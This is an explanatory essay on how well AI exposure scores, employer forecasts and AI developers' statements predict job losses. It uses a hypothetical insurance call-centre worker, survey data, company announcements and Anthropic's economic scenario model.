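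Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the 18-point gap almost unchanged, although some critics blamed the gap on the rise in rates that began in March 2022. Remote work is harder to rule out, because the evidence conflicts. Using online profiles and job advertisements, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between exposure and junior hiring, but in the ADP data the link remained after the same kind of adjustment for remote work.

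The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13 percentage points in ADP's payroll data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey figure was not clearly different from zero. The two sources agreed in professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They disagreed most in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the disagreement, and other government records show a pattern by age and industry similar to ADP's.

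Anthropic tested its own measure with the government's monthly household survey and found no clear increase in unemployment among the most exposed workers. The test could have detected an increase of about 1 percentage point. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting new jobs in exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, but this was barely statistically significant. There was no decline for older workers.

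### What Danish employers' use of AI adds

An exposure score can't show whether the employers that cut jobs were the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard addressed this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026, revised from a 2025 paper) by linking surveys of Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The main survey, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support.

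The economists compared how earnings and hours changed after ChatGPT's release between people who used chatbots and people who didn't, and between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and workplaces that didn't. The average effects were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects above 2 percent. The economists found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, even though employers had made real changes. In workplaces with active chatbot programmes, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks because of AI.

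Young workers' employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. If AI were replacing these workers directly, the losses should have been greater where employers had adopted it.

The Danish result could still be consistent with an effect of AI. A company that doesn't use AI may lose customers to one that does, or may stop hiring because it expects to automate soon. The comparison workplaces also had some AI use, since about 41 percent of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used them at work anyway. Even so, the study is good evidence that exposure scores had not identified jobs that AI was eliminating by the end of 2024. It can't show what has happened since. The American gap grew from 15 to 19 percent after the Danish data ended, and AI agents that handle whole calls are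 a different product from a chatbot that helps someone write an email.

### Why equal exposure can mean fewer jobs or more

The number of jobs depends on how much a company sells and how much labour each sale requires:

jobs = units sold × labour per unit.

AI reduces the labour needed to produce each unit. It may also lower the price, which may lead customers to buy more. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage increase in sales when the price falls by 1 percent.

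Imagine two businesses, each with 200 workers who spend half their time on tasks that AI can speed up, so the occupations have the same exposure. One answers calls about insurance claims. Making those calls cheaper to answer doesn't cause more accidents, so its elasticity of demand is only 0.2. The other writes software for small companies, many of which couldn't afford any before, and its elasticity is 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose wages stay the same and prices fall in line with labour costs.

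| Business | What AI does to the exposed half of the work | Labour per unit | Change in units sold | Jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims calls | Halves the time | 0.75 | +6% | 159 |
| Software | Halves the time | 0.75 | +78% | 267 |
| Claims calls | Does it all | 0.50 | +15% | 115 |
| Software | Does it all | 0.50 | +300% | 400 |

With the same AI exposure, employment could fall by more than 40 percent or double. Employment falls if the price elasticity of demand is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Higher output per worker makes the change larger in either direction.

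This works only while people still have to do some of the work. If AI could do all of the software work, the business would need no programmers however much it sold. The β score can hide this difference. An occupation scores 0.5 if half its tasks are E1 and half are E0, but also if every task is E2. People still have to do half the tasks in the first occupation, while better software might eventually do everything in the second.

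Anthropic summarises several ways economists have proposed to account for the remaining tasks. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb show that where every step has to go right, employment may not change until AI has reached all of an occupation's tasks. Menaka Hampole and colleagues argue that exposure reduces demand for labour on average, but less when it is concentrated in a few tasks, presumably because workers can spend more time on the others. David Autor and Neil Thompson stress how much expertise the remaining tasks require. If AI takes over the simple calls and leaves only difficult claims, the insurer might want fewer but better-paid representatives, and Dana's chances of keeping her job would depend on whether she could do the harder work.

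None of the scores includes demand. Employment in Dana's occupation will probably fall, because cheaper calls won't lead to many more calls. The likely direction is much less clear for programmers, whose observed exposure is even higher.

### Who could cope with losing a job

Exposure also doesn't measure how badly losing a job would hurt workers. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) built a separate index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations covering 95.9 percent of the American workforce. According to an article from Brookings, an American research organisation, the index is based on workers' savings, their age, the number of jobs nearby and how easily their skills transfer to other work.

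Workers who are highly exposed to AI are often well placed to cope with losing their jobs. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, or 71 percent, are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million have high exposure and low adaptive capacity. They work mainly in clerical and administrative jobs, and 86 percent of them are women.

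A government with limited money for retraining could use the index to decide where to offer it first. A software developer with savings in a large city and a clerk with none in a small town might have the same exposure, but the clerk would probably gain more from help. But the index is an average for each occupation, and people in the same occupation differ greatly. At 44, Dana might have a year's pay in the bank and live near three other insurers, or have debts and live an hour from the nearest one. The index also doesn't make job loss easier to predict, because having little savings doesn't make a worker more likely to be replaced by AI.

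### Would a score justify warning Dana?

Dana's occupation ranks near the top on observed exposure, but that isn't a good enough reason to tell her that her job is at risk. Taking the safer, lower-paid job makes sense only if her risk of a layoff is above about 40 percent. In the ADP data, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations ended up about 2 percent lower than it would have been with average growth. Even if layoffs accounted for that entire difference, about 2 in every 100 workers would have lost their jobs over three and a half years.

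Her own occupation has done worse, shrinking by perhaps 11 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That figure is more informative than any exposure score, but it is below the 20 percent risk that would justify an evening course, and ordinary turnover could explain all of it.

An 18-year-old thinking of applying to call centres has more reason to pay attention, because the evidence of a decline is strongest for people of about that age and concerns hiring rather than layoffs. It would be fair to warn them that entry-level jobs in occupations like call-centre work have become harder to get, and that AI may be part of the reason.

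To warn Dana, someone would need to know what her employer is doing. The insurer can count how many of its calls the AI agent resolves without a person, and it knows how many representatives usually leave each year. An exposure score includes neither number, and Dana could learn much more about her job from them than from the score.

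## Can a company that deploys AI forecast its own job cuts?

A company can usually say which roles an AI system puts at risk well before it can say how many jobs it will cut. It can rarely give a date for layoffs until it has decided on one. Companies' forecasts of AI job cuts have mostly been too high when researchers have compared them with later reports. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32 percent of respondents to a 2025 survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but 14 percent reported a reduction a year later.

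### What an employer knows at each stage

Dana's employer would probably have tried the AI agent on a sample of calls before buying it. The table shows the employer's plans from that pilot to the layoff.

| Stage | What the insurer has learned | What it could honestly announce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot, late 2026 | How well the agent handles a sample of calls | That it is testing AI on the representatives' work |
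| Purchase, early 2027 | What the agent costs and when it will start | The role at risk and the agent's start date |
| Redesign of work, March 2027 | Which calls people will still answer, and how long those take | A range for the number of jobs, and a rough period |
| Hiring freeze, spring 2027 onwards | How quickly people are leaving | That it won't fill vacancies, and a narrower range for layoffs |
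| Layoff decision, September 2028 | Who will go, and when | Names and dates |

A company could therefore honestly name the affected role when it buys the AI, estimate the number of job cuts while it redesigns the work, and give an exact date only once it decides on layoffs. Companies don't always follow this order, and some freeze hiring before they have bought anything because they expect to automate.

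The number comes from simple arithmetic with uncertain inputs:

representatives needed = calls left for people ÷ calls each representative can answer.

Suppose the 200 representatives answer 10,000 calls a day, or 50 each. If the agent resolves 60 percent of the calls, it leaves 4,000 for people. These are harder, so each representative handles only 40 a day, and the insurer needs 100 representatives. If the agent resolves only 32 percent, the insurer needs 170. If it resolves 60 percent but customers call 10 percent more often, the insurer needs 110.

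A pilot gives poor estimates of these inputs. Managers tend to start with easy calls, and a few weeks of testing may not show how many customers call back because the agent didn't solve their problem. The insurer learns much more once the agent is answering real calls every day.

Layoffs are harder to forecast than jobs because they also depend on how many people leave:

layoffs = current staff − representatives needed − people who leave.

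The insurer already knows which role it is cutting and roughly when, but its layoff estimate still covers a wide range. If it expects to need between 100 and 140 representatives and between 30 and 50 to leave by September 2028, it could lay off as few as 10 people or as many as 70.

### What executives expect

Most executives expect AI to have little effect on their own company's headcount. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90 percent said AI had not affected employment at their company over the past three years. For the next three years, 63 percent expected no effect, 18 percent expected a fall of less than 5 percent and 8 percent expected a larger fall. The average forecast was a 0.7 percent fall, equivalent to about 1.75 million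 jobs across the four countries.

To calculate that average, the economists counted every small fall as 2.5 percent and every large one as 7.5 percent. If all companies count equally, the 8 percent that expected large falls account for more than half of the expected losses (8 × 7.5 = 60, compared with 18 × 2.5 = 45). The survey put a company expecting to lose 6 percent of its jobs in the same category as one expecting to lose 40 percent, so it can't show how many companies are planning cuts on the scale of Dana's call centre, where a warning would matter most.

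Expectations also changed quickly. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8 percent over three years. The following winter, they expected a reduction of 1.4 percent. By summer 2026, executives in seven countries expected almost no net effect over the next three years, although more than 40 percent of companies expected either gains or losses. The wider set of countries may explain part of that shift. Even so, a company that gave its staff a three-year forecast might have to revise it within months.

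American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their company by 0.5 percent, while American executives expected it to reduce employment by 1.2 percent. The executives may be wrong, but the gap suggests that many workers would be surprised by their employer's forecast.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, over the same winter (*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, 2026). The executives reported essentially no effect of AI on employment in 2025. Their forecasts for 2026, scaled up to the whole economy, implied that AI would reduce employment by 0.4 percent, which Fortune (2026) reported as about 502,000 jobs. The expected losses were concentrated in large companies, which expected to cut 0.8 percent of their jobs because of AI, according to a summary by the same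 economists, *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026). Small companies expected slight gains.

The survey also shows that a company can name roles AI will replace and still expect few job cuts. When the economists asked which roles and responsibilities AI would replace, 44 percent of companies named some, 50 percent said none and 6 percent were unsure. On average, the companies that named some expected AI to reduce their employment by only 0.55 percent in 2026, or five or six jobs in a company of 1,000, though Fortune described them as planning AI-related job cuts. A representative who learned only that her role was on such a list would have little reason to quit.

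Much of the expected loss would fall on applicants. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British companies that expected AI to reduce their workforce how they would do it, and the companies expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) found that 63 to 65 percent of companies expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years, but expectations were more negative for entry-level than for experienced workers.

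Finance chiefs at large British companies seem more pessimistic. The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 52 percent expected AI to reduce headcount. This is a share of companies, not jobs, so the total loss could be small. If all the companies were the same size and each of those 52 percent cut 1 percent of its workforce, the total loss would be about half a percent of jobs.

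### How accurate have these forecasts been?

Executives are good at forecasting ordinary changes in their own companies. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives' forecasts of sales and employment growth over the next year closely matched what happened. Baslandze and colleagues found similar accuracy for sales, prices, costs and wages, but did not check employment forecasts.

That record only weakly supports forecasts of AI job cuts. A company that grew last year can often make a decent forecast by assuming it will grow again, but AI could change a trend that has held for years. Yotzov and colleagues warn that extrapolating from the recent past could lead to major errors. A company can also forecast its total headcount correctly but be wrong about AI's effect, for instance if the AI agent disappoints and a recession forces the same number of cuts. A close match between forecasts and outcomes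 across thousands of companies also doesn't rule out a large error at any one of them.

The few direct checks on companies' forecasts about AI are less encouraging. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys businesses in its region every August. *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) and *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) each report that year's results. The survey figures below cover service companies that used AI or planned to.

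| Forecast | Share expecting it | Share reporting it a year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| McKinsey, 2025: smaller headcount within a year | 32% | 14% |
| New York Fed, 2024: layoffs within six months | About 13% | 1% |
| New York Fed, 2025: layoffs within six months | 13% | 4% |
| New York Fed, 2025: less hiring within six months | Nearly 25% | 15% |

If the same organisations answered McKinsey both times, at most 44 percent of those that expected a reduction had one (14 ÷ 32). The true figure would be lower if some reductions happened at organisations that hadn't expected any. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that expected reductions exceeded observed ones in nearly all business functions. It may be using the same McKinsey data, since it also says that a third of organisations expected cuts.

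The New York comparisons are inexact because the forecasts and the later surveys cover different periods. In August 2025, companies forecast layoffs up to about February 2026, but a year later the bank asked about layoffs since about February 2026. A company that laid people off in November 2025, as it had predicted, would not appear in the last column. The 2024 forecast has the same problem. The results also vary a lot between surveys, with 10 percent of these companies reporting AI layoffs in the 2024 survey and 1 percent in the 2025 survey.

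Still, McKinsey's forecasts and results do cover the same periods, and its forecasts were also too high. The forecasts by customer-service leaders in Gartner's surveys probably were too. Companies may have been wrong only about the timing, in which case some of the missing cuts will come later. That would hardly help someone who took a worse job in 2025 to avoid a layoff that hadn't come by 2026. The overestimates haven't made companies more cautious. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 39 percent expected AI to reduce headcount in the coming year.

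### Five announcements and what followed

The five company announcements below show what a worker could have done with a forecast. They range from a vague memo to notice of a layoff that the employer had already decided on.

| Announcement | Role | Number | Date | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM, May 2023 | Back office, such as human resources | About 7,800 | Within five years | AI did the work of a few hundred people in human resources by 2025 |
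| BT, May 2023 | Broad areas of work | 40,000 to 55,000, about 10,000 of them because of AI | By 2030 | Too early to judge |
| Klarna, August 2024 | None | From 3,800 staff to 2,000 | "Coming years" | About 3,000 staff by late 2025 |
| Amazon, June 2025 | Corporate staff in general | None | "Next few years" | About 30,000 corporate job cuts announced by January 2026 |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia, July 2025 | Customer service | 45 | Immediate | Bank reversed the cuts in August 2025 |

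IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the company expected to suspend or slow hiring in back-office functions, which had about 26,000 workers. *IBM’s CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work* (Ford, 2023) quotes him as saying that AI and automation could easily replace 30 percent of them over five years. SCMP, a Hong Kong newspaper, put that at roughly 7,800 jobs and added that part of the reduction would come from not replacing people who left. This warning was useful to a student who hoped to work in human resources at IBM, but much less so to someone already there, because an average cut of 6 percent of these jobs a year might be no larger than ordinary turnover.

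IBM soon made the warning less clear by saying there was "no blanket hiring 'pause'" but that it was being very selective about jobs that don't deal directly with clients, according to City AM's *IBM could replace almost 8,000 jobs with AI*. In 2025 Krishna told *The Wall Street Journal* that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, and that IBM's total employment had risen because it was hiring more programmers and salespeople. The figure of 7,800 jobs looks too high, although human resources is only part of the back office and the five years don't end until 2028.

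BT, the British telecommunications company, gave its staff more information. It had about 130,000 employees and contractors and expected to have between 75,000 and 90,000 by the end of the decade. It attributed only about 10,000 of the cuts to AI and automation, and said many of the others would come when it finished building its fibre network. Engineers who installed fibre could tell that their work would run out whether or not AI improved, and they had several years to prepare. In 2025 Allison Kirkby, who had since become chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that AI might make BT smaller still, so its workforce may fall below 75,000.

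Klarna, a Swedish payments company, planned to shrink by not replacing people who left. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, put ordinary turnover at about 20 percent a year. At that rate, a company that hired nobody would go from 3,800 staff to about 1,950 in three years (3,800 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The forecast was mainly a warning to job applicants, and it was unreliable even for those seeking customer service work. Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents, but in 2025 it began recruiting customer service staff again after Siemiatkowski acknowledged that cost-cutting had lowered the quality of service.

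Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in a memo that AI would probably reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years, but he didn't name who would lose their jobs. Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts four months later and another 16,000 in January 2026. Jassy was right that the workforce would shrink, though he attributed the first round of cuts to the company's culture rather than to AI. Amazon had about 350,000 corporate employees, so even someone who knew the total number of cuts in advance would have put their own risk at only about 9 percent, and the memo didn't help them judge whether it was higher.

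The Commonwealth Bank specified which role it would cut and how many jobs, and was wrong. It said a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, so it no longer needed 45 people. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The bank apologised, said it had not properly considered all the relevant factors, and let the 45 keep their jobs. It had misjudged the number of calls left for people, which is the most basic input in the insurer's calculation. The bank made this mistake with the bot already running, so the insurer could easily make it when forecasting 20 months ahead.

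### Why most early warnings would be false alarms

Even a fairly accurate forecast produces mostly false alarms if the company is cutting few of its jobs. Imagine a company with 10,000 jobs that will cut 3 percent of them, or 300. Its managers don't yet know which. Their forecast catches 70 percent of the jobs that will go and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest:

- correct warnings: 0.70 × 300 = 210
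- false alarms: 0.10 × 9,700 = 970
- share of warnings that are correct: 210 ÷ (210 + 970) = 18 percent

The company warns 1,180 people, and 970 of them keep their jobs. The forecast is still informative, because the flagged workers' risk is 18 percent, six times the company average of 3 percent, while the risk for everyone else is only about 1 percent. But 18 percent is just below the level at which Dana's evening course would be worth paying for, and far below the 40 percent at which she should take a safer job for less pay. It would be sensible to respond to such a warning by saving some money and updating a CV.

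Now suppose the company waits until it has redesigned the work, then reassesses only the 1,180 jobs it flagged. If the second forecast is as accurate as the first, it correctly flags 70 percent of the jobs that will be cut and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others.

| | First warning | Second warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs considered | 10,000 | 1,180 |
| Of these, jobs the company will cut | 300 | 210 |
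| Correct warnings | 210 | 147 |
| False alarms | 970 | 97 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 18% | 60% |

A risk of 60 percent is high enough to justify taking the course or leaving for the safer job. The second warning is more reliable because 18 percent of the jobs in the group it covers will be cut, compared with 3 percent for the first. It works only if the company has learned something new since the first warning, because managers who repeated the forecast with the same information would flag the same 970 people again.

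The second warning also has drawbacks. The people who receive it have less time to act. The company correctly warns 63 people the first time, then tells them they are no longer at risk, and later cuts their jobs. Another 90 people lose their jobs without receiving either warning.

A company that knows which department it will shrink can avoid much of this problem. The insurer will cut half of its 200 representatives' jobs. If its managers could predict which ones with the same accuracy, they would flag 70 of the 100 jobs that will go and 10 of the 100 that will stay, so 88 percent of the warnings would be correct. It therefore makes more sense for an employer to give early warning to one call centre than to a whole company.

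### How to announce an uncertain plan

The insurer could tell its staff about the plan without claiming to know the outcome. It could give a range, as BT did. "Between 10 and 70 layoffs" is more honest than "about 60", and companies already give investors ranges for future sales. Managers might choose a range so wide that they can't be wrong, but they could reduce that risk by stating how confident they are, for example that there is a four in five chance of the number falling inside the range. If a company published many such forecasts, its staff could check whether about four in five were right.

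The insurer could also make a conditional forecast, saying that it will need about 100 representatives if the AI agent resolves 60 percent of calls and about 170 if it resolves 32 percent. If the insurer published the percentage of calls resolved every month, Dana could follow the agent's progress herself. At the Commonwealth Bank, a published count of calls might have exposed the mistake before anyone received notice. But representatives who know their jobs depend on one number may be less willing to help the agent improve, and managers could change how they count a resolved call.

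Scheduled updates would help most with false alarms. If the company with 10,000 jobs promised a second forecast in six months, 873 of the 970 people it had wrongly warned would then hear that they were no longer at risk. Many of them could put off costly decisions until that date. Staff would also worry less when they heard nothing, because they would know when to expect news. But the employer has to publish each update even when nothing has changed, or people will assume the worst.

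These formats work best together. In March 2027, the insurer might write:

> We expect to need between 100 and 140 customer-service representatives by the end of 2028, down from 200. We will stop filling vacancies now. Depending on how many people leave, we expect to lay off between 10 and 70, none of them before July 2028. If the AI agent resolves fewer than half of calls by December, we will raise our estimate of how many representatives we need. We will publish the agent's results every month and a new forecast every quarter.

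Dana would learn from this that if she stays and 30 to 50 of her colleagues leave, her chance of a layoff is between about 7 percent (10 layoffs among the 150 people remaining) and 41 percent (70 among 170). She could start saving immediately and wait for the December results before deciding whether to pay for a course.

Small employers can't use ranges in the same way. The German tax advisers in *Beliefs about Bots* expected to dismiss an average of 23 percent of their staff over three years, which is about one person in an office of four. With so few staff, a forecast would nearly identify who will be dismissed, so an honest conversation with that person would be more useful than a published number.

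## What can AI developers know about coming job losses?

AI developers usually learn what AI will be able to do before anyone else, but they know little about which employers will cut jobs as a result. Their leaders have predicted AI's progress fairly well over the past 18 months. The best-known job forecast from a developer was that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent by 2030. So far the American rate hasn't moved towards that range, and it was 4.0 percent in November 2026.

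### What a developer can and can't see

Suppose the insurer's AI agent runs on a model made by another company. That developer can test a new version on typical customer calls months before the insurer hears of it. After the release, it can measure how much work its own customers give the model. But the developer can't see much of what determines how many representatives the insurer lays off.

| What affects Dana's job | What the developer knows |
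| --- | --- |
| Which calls AI can answer | A lot, from testing models before release |
| How many calls AI answers now | The amount of use, if the insurer buys directly |
| How many customers call | Little |
| How many representatives leave each year | Nothing |
| Whether the insurer will cut staff or offer more service | Nothing, unless the insurer tells it |
| Whether other employers near Dana are hiring | No more than anyone else |

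Even with accurate usage figures, a developer could misjudge how many people will be laid off. Suppose an insurer's AI agent answers 6,000 calls a day and a human representative answers 50. The developer might conclude that the insurer can do without 120 people. But the insurer might cut only 100 jobs, because the calls left for people take longer, and lay off only 60 people, because 40 have already left. The developer's estimate would then be twice the number of layoffs. If the insurer bought its agent from a software company that uses the developer's model, the developer might see only that company's total traffic.

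A developer does have one advantage over any single employer, because it sells to many of them. If insurers, banks and retailers all start automating calls in the same six months, the developer could see the trend before any of them does. That would matter to Dana, because notice of a layoff is much less useful when every call centre nearby is shrinking too.

Even AI developers can't predict very far ahead what AI will be able to do. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) says the company can't confidently forecast AI's capabilities even a few years from now, and it bases its recommendations on AI that already exists or will arrive within about a year. A developer able to see a year ahead could have said in early 2026 that agents able to answer routine insurance calls would be on sale by early 2027. Dana would have heard this more than two years before her layoff, but she wouldn't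 have known whether her employer would buy one of these agents.

### Amodei's warning about white-collar jobs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much bolder forecast in May 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports him as saying that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. This is Axios' paraphrase, and "could" gives no probability. In the remarks quoted directly, Amodei describes a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and 20 percent of people have no job.

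Amodei gave mostly technical reasons. He said AI models were improving quickly, and he expected companies to move from using them to help workers to using them to do the work, perhaps within two years. Axios reports no calculation behind either percentage. Amodei said developers had a duty to be honest about what was coming, and that workers would be slightly better off if the warning got through. He gave the interview after a day on stage promoting Anthropic's products, and Axios reports that critics accused AI companies of hype.

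Nobody can call the forecast wrong before May 2030, but unemployment would have to rise very quickly for it to come true. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the November rate fell because people left the labour force. The labour force shrank by 1 million over the year. Counting all of those people as unemployed would raise the rate only to about 4.6 percent, given a labour force of roughly 170 million. Reaching 10 percent by May 2030 would take about 10 million more unemployed people, or roughly 240,000 a month.

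The other part of Amodei's forecast has been a little more accurate. In American payroll data, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 11 percent since late 2022. Amodei predicted a much larger fall, of half, and AI may have caused only part of this one.

Amodei's account of what will happen has shifted since then. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, traces the changes:

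- In January 2026, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid workers.
- In May, he suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent could expand to fill people's time and make them about ten times as productive.
- In June, he again warned of lasting job losses and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

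The May version is more hopeful, but if each worker produces ten times as much, employment holds steady only when customers also buy ten times as much. Amodei wrote in the June essay that significant, lasting job loss "may be an intrinsic property of the technology" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). None of these statements, as reported, includes a new unemployment figure or a new date.

### How economists replied

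Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, gave one of the most detailed replies in July 2026, writing that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory found that unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude had not worsened relative to other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

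McCrory also pointed out that there is no occupation in which Claude handles every task. This is good evidence against whole occupations disappearing soon, but weaker evidence against job losses, because the insurer can cut half its representatives' jobs while people still do some of every task. McCrory acknowledged that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened, and that much larger effects were possible if AI began to automate innovation.

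An economist interviewed by Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected to dismissing American workers as unable to find other work, but also thought the United States was badly unprepared for mass unemployment and should start planning for it. A forecast of job losses can therefore give even people who doubt it a reason to prepare, if the preparations, such as better unemployment insurance, would be useful anyway.

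### From one executive to "experts"

Senator Josh Hawley repeated the forecast in November 2025, when he and Senator Mark Warner announced a bill to make large companies report AI's effects on jobs. Hawley said experts were projecting that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025).

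The figure almost certainly came from Amodei. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* reports that the senators cited his warning, along with other forecasts about AI at work, as the reason for the bill. Hawley kept the "could" but attributed the forecast to "experts" rather than one executive, which makes the number sound like a consensus. He also changed "one to five years" from May 2025 to five years from November, which made the deadline six months later.

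### Who has forecast AI progress well?

Amodei's job forecast is harder to dismiss because developers have been fairly good at predicting AI progress. The writer Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

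| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | Todd, who expected more than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
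| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | The median AI researcher in a 2024 survey | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, found by AI, in September 2026 |

Todd chose which forecasts to review, and several were Todd's own, so the review isn't systematic. But most of the errors are large and in the same direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, checked its predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised that to about 75 percent. At 75 percent, an advance they expected in a year takes 16 months, which is a small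 error for such an aggressive forecast.

Todd and most other forecasters, however, correctly expected no large effect on employment by now. Many people who underestimated AI progress were therefore more accurate about jobs than Amodei's warning has been so far. Some of that accuracy may be luck, since people who underestimate AI also tend to expect few job losses.

Todd's rule also implies that a long forecast from a developer is of little use to a worker. If events predicted for one to five years ahead took up to three times as long, Amodei's 10 percent unemployment could arrive at any time until 2040, when Dana will be 57. Todd derived the rule from short forecasts about AI, so it may be too generous to long forecasts about jobs.

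### Why better AI may not mean fewer jobs

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built a model for Anthropic that traces the steps between AI's abilities and unemployment. It requires five assumptions about AI: how many tasks it affects, how widely people use it for them, how much more productive it makes them, how much of that use replaces workers rather than assisting them, and how many new tasks appear. It also requires assumptions about how hard it is to change occupation and how slowly wages adjust. A developer has inside knowledge of how many tasks AI affects, and some data on how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity and how often it replaces workers.

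The economists ran the model for three scenarios up to 2030. The figures below come from their work, Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model.

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
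| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Knowledge-work employment | Little change | −4% | More than −20% |
| Unemployment | 0.1 points higher | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |
| Workers' share of income, now about 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but knowledge-work employment falls by only 4 percent. Someone who predicted AI's abilities perfectly but assumed that jobs would fall in proportion would overestimate the losses twelvefold. Part of the gap exists because people in that scenario still do most knowledge work without AI. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) quotes Anton Korinek, one of the economists, making the point that AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

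Demand explains another part. The model's assumed elasticity between tasks is 0.5, so halving the labour cost of a task cuts the labour it needs by only 29 percent (0.5 × 2^0.5 = 0.71) if everything else is unchanged. Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1, above which job losses become gains. Some of the economists who reviewed the model doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

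Only the extreme scenario produces unemployment in Amodei's range, and no scenario comes near 20 percent. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself and employers that adopt it quickly, and some reviewers thought the scenario was better seen as a thought experiment. But the model leaves out recessions, advances in robotics and the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less, causing further layoffs. Any of these could push unemployment higher.

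The economists describe the scenarios as comparisons rather than predictions and attach no probabilities to them. They also divide workers into two groups, knowledge workers and everyone else, so Dana is in the same group as the insurer's chief executive. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so a low unemployment rate in 2026 is compatible with all three. Korinek expects it to become clear in the next year or two how fast AI is improving and spreading. Developers can measure both, and those measurements would give an earlier signal than unemployment.

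### What developers publish

Anthropic's main regular publication on work is the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude in different occupations and countries. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that he hoped the index would lead other companies to share similar data. Dana could learn from it that people use Claude heavily for customer service, and whether Claude mostly does the work or helps a person do it. But she couldn't use it to learn about her employer or about call centres that use a competitor's model.

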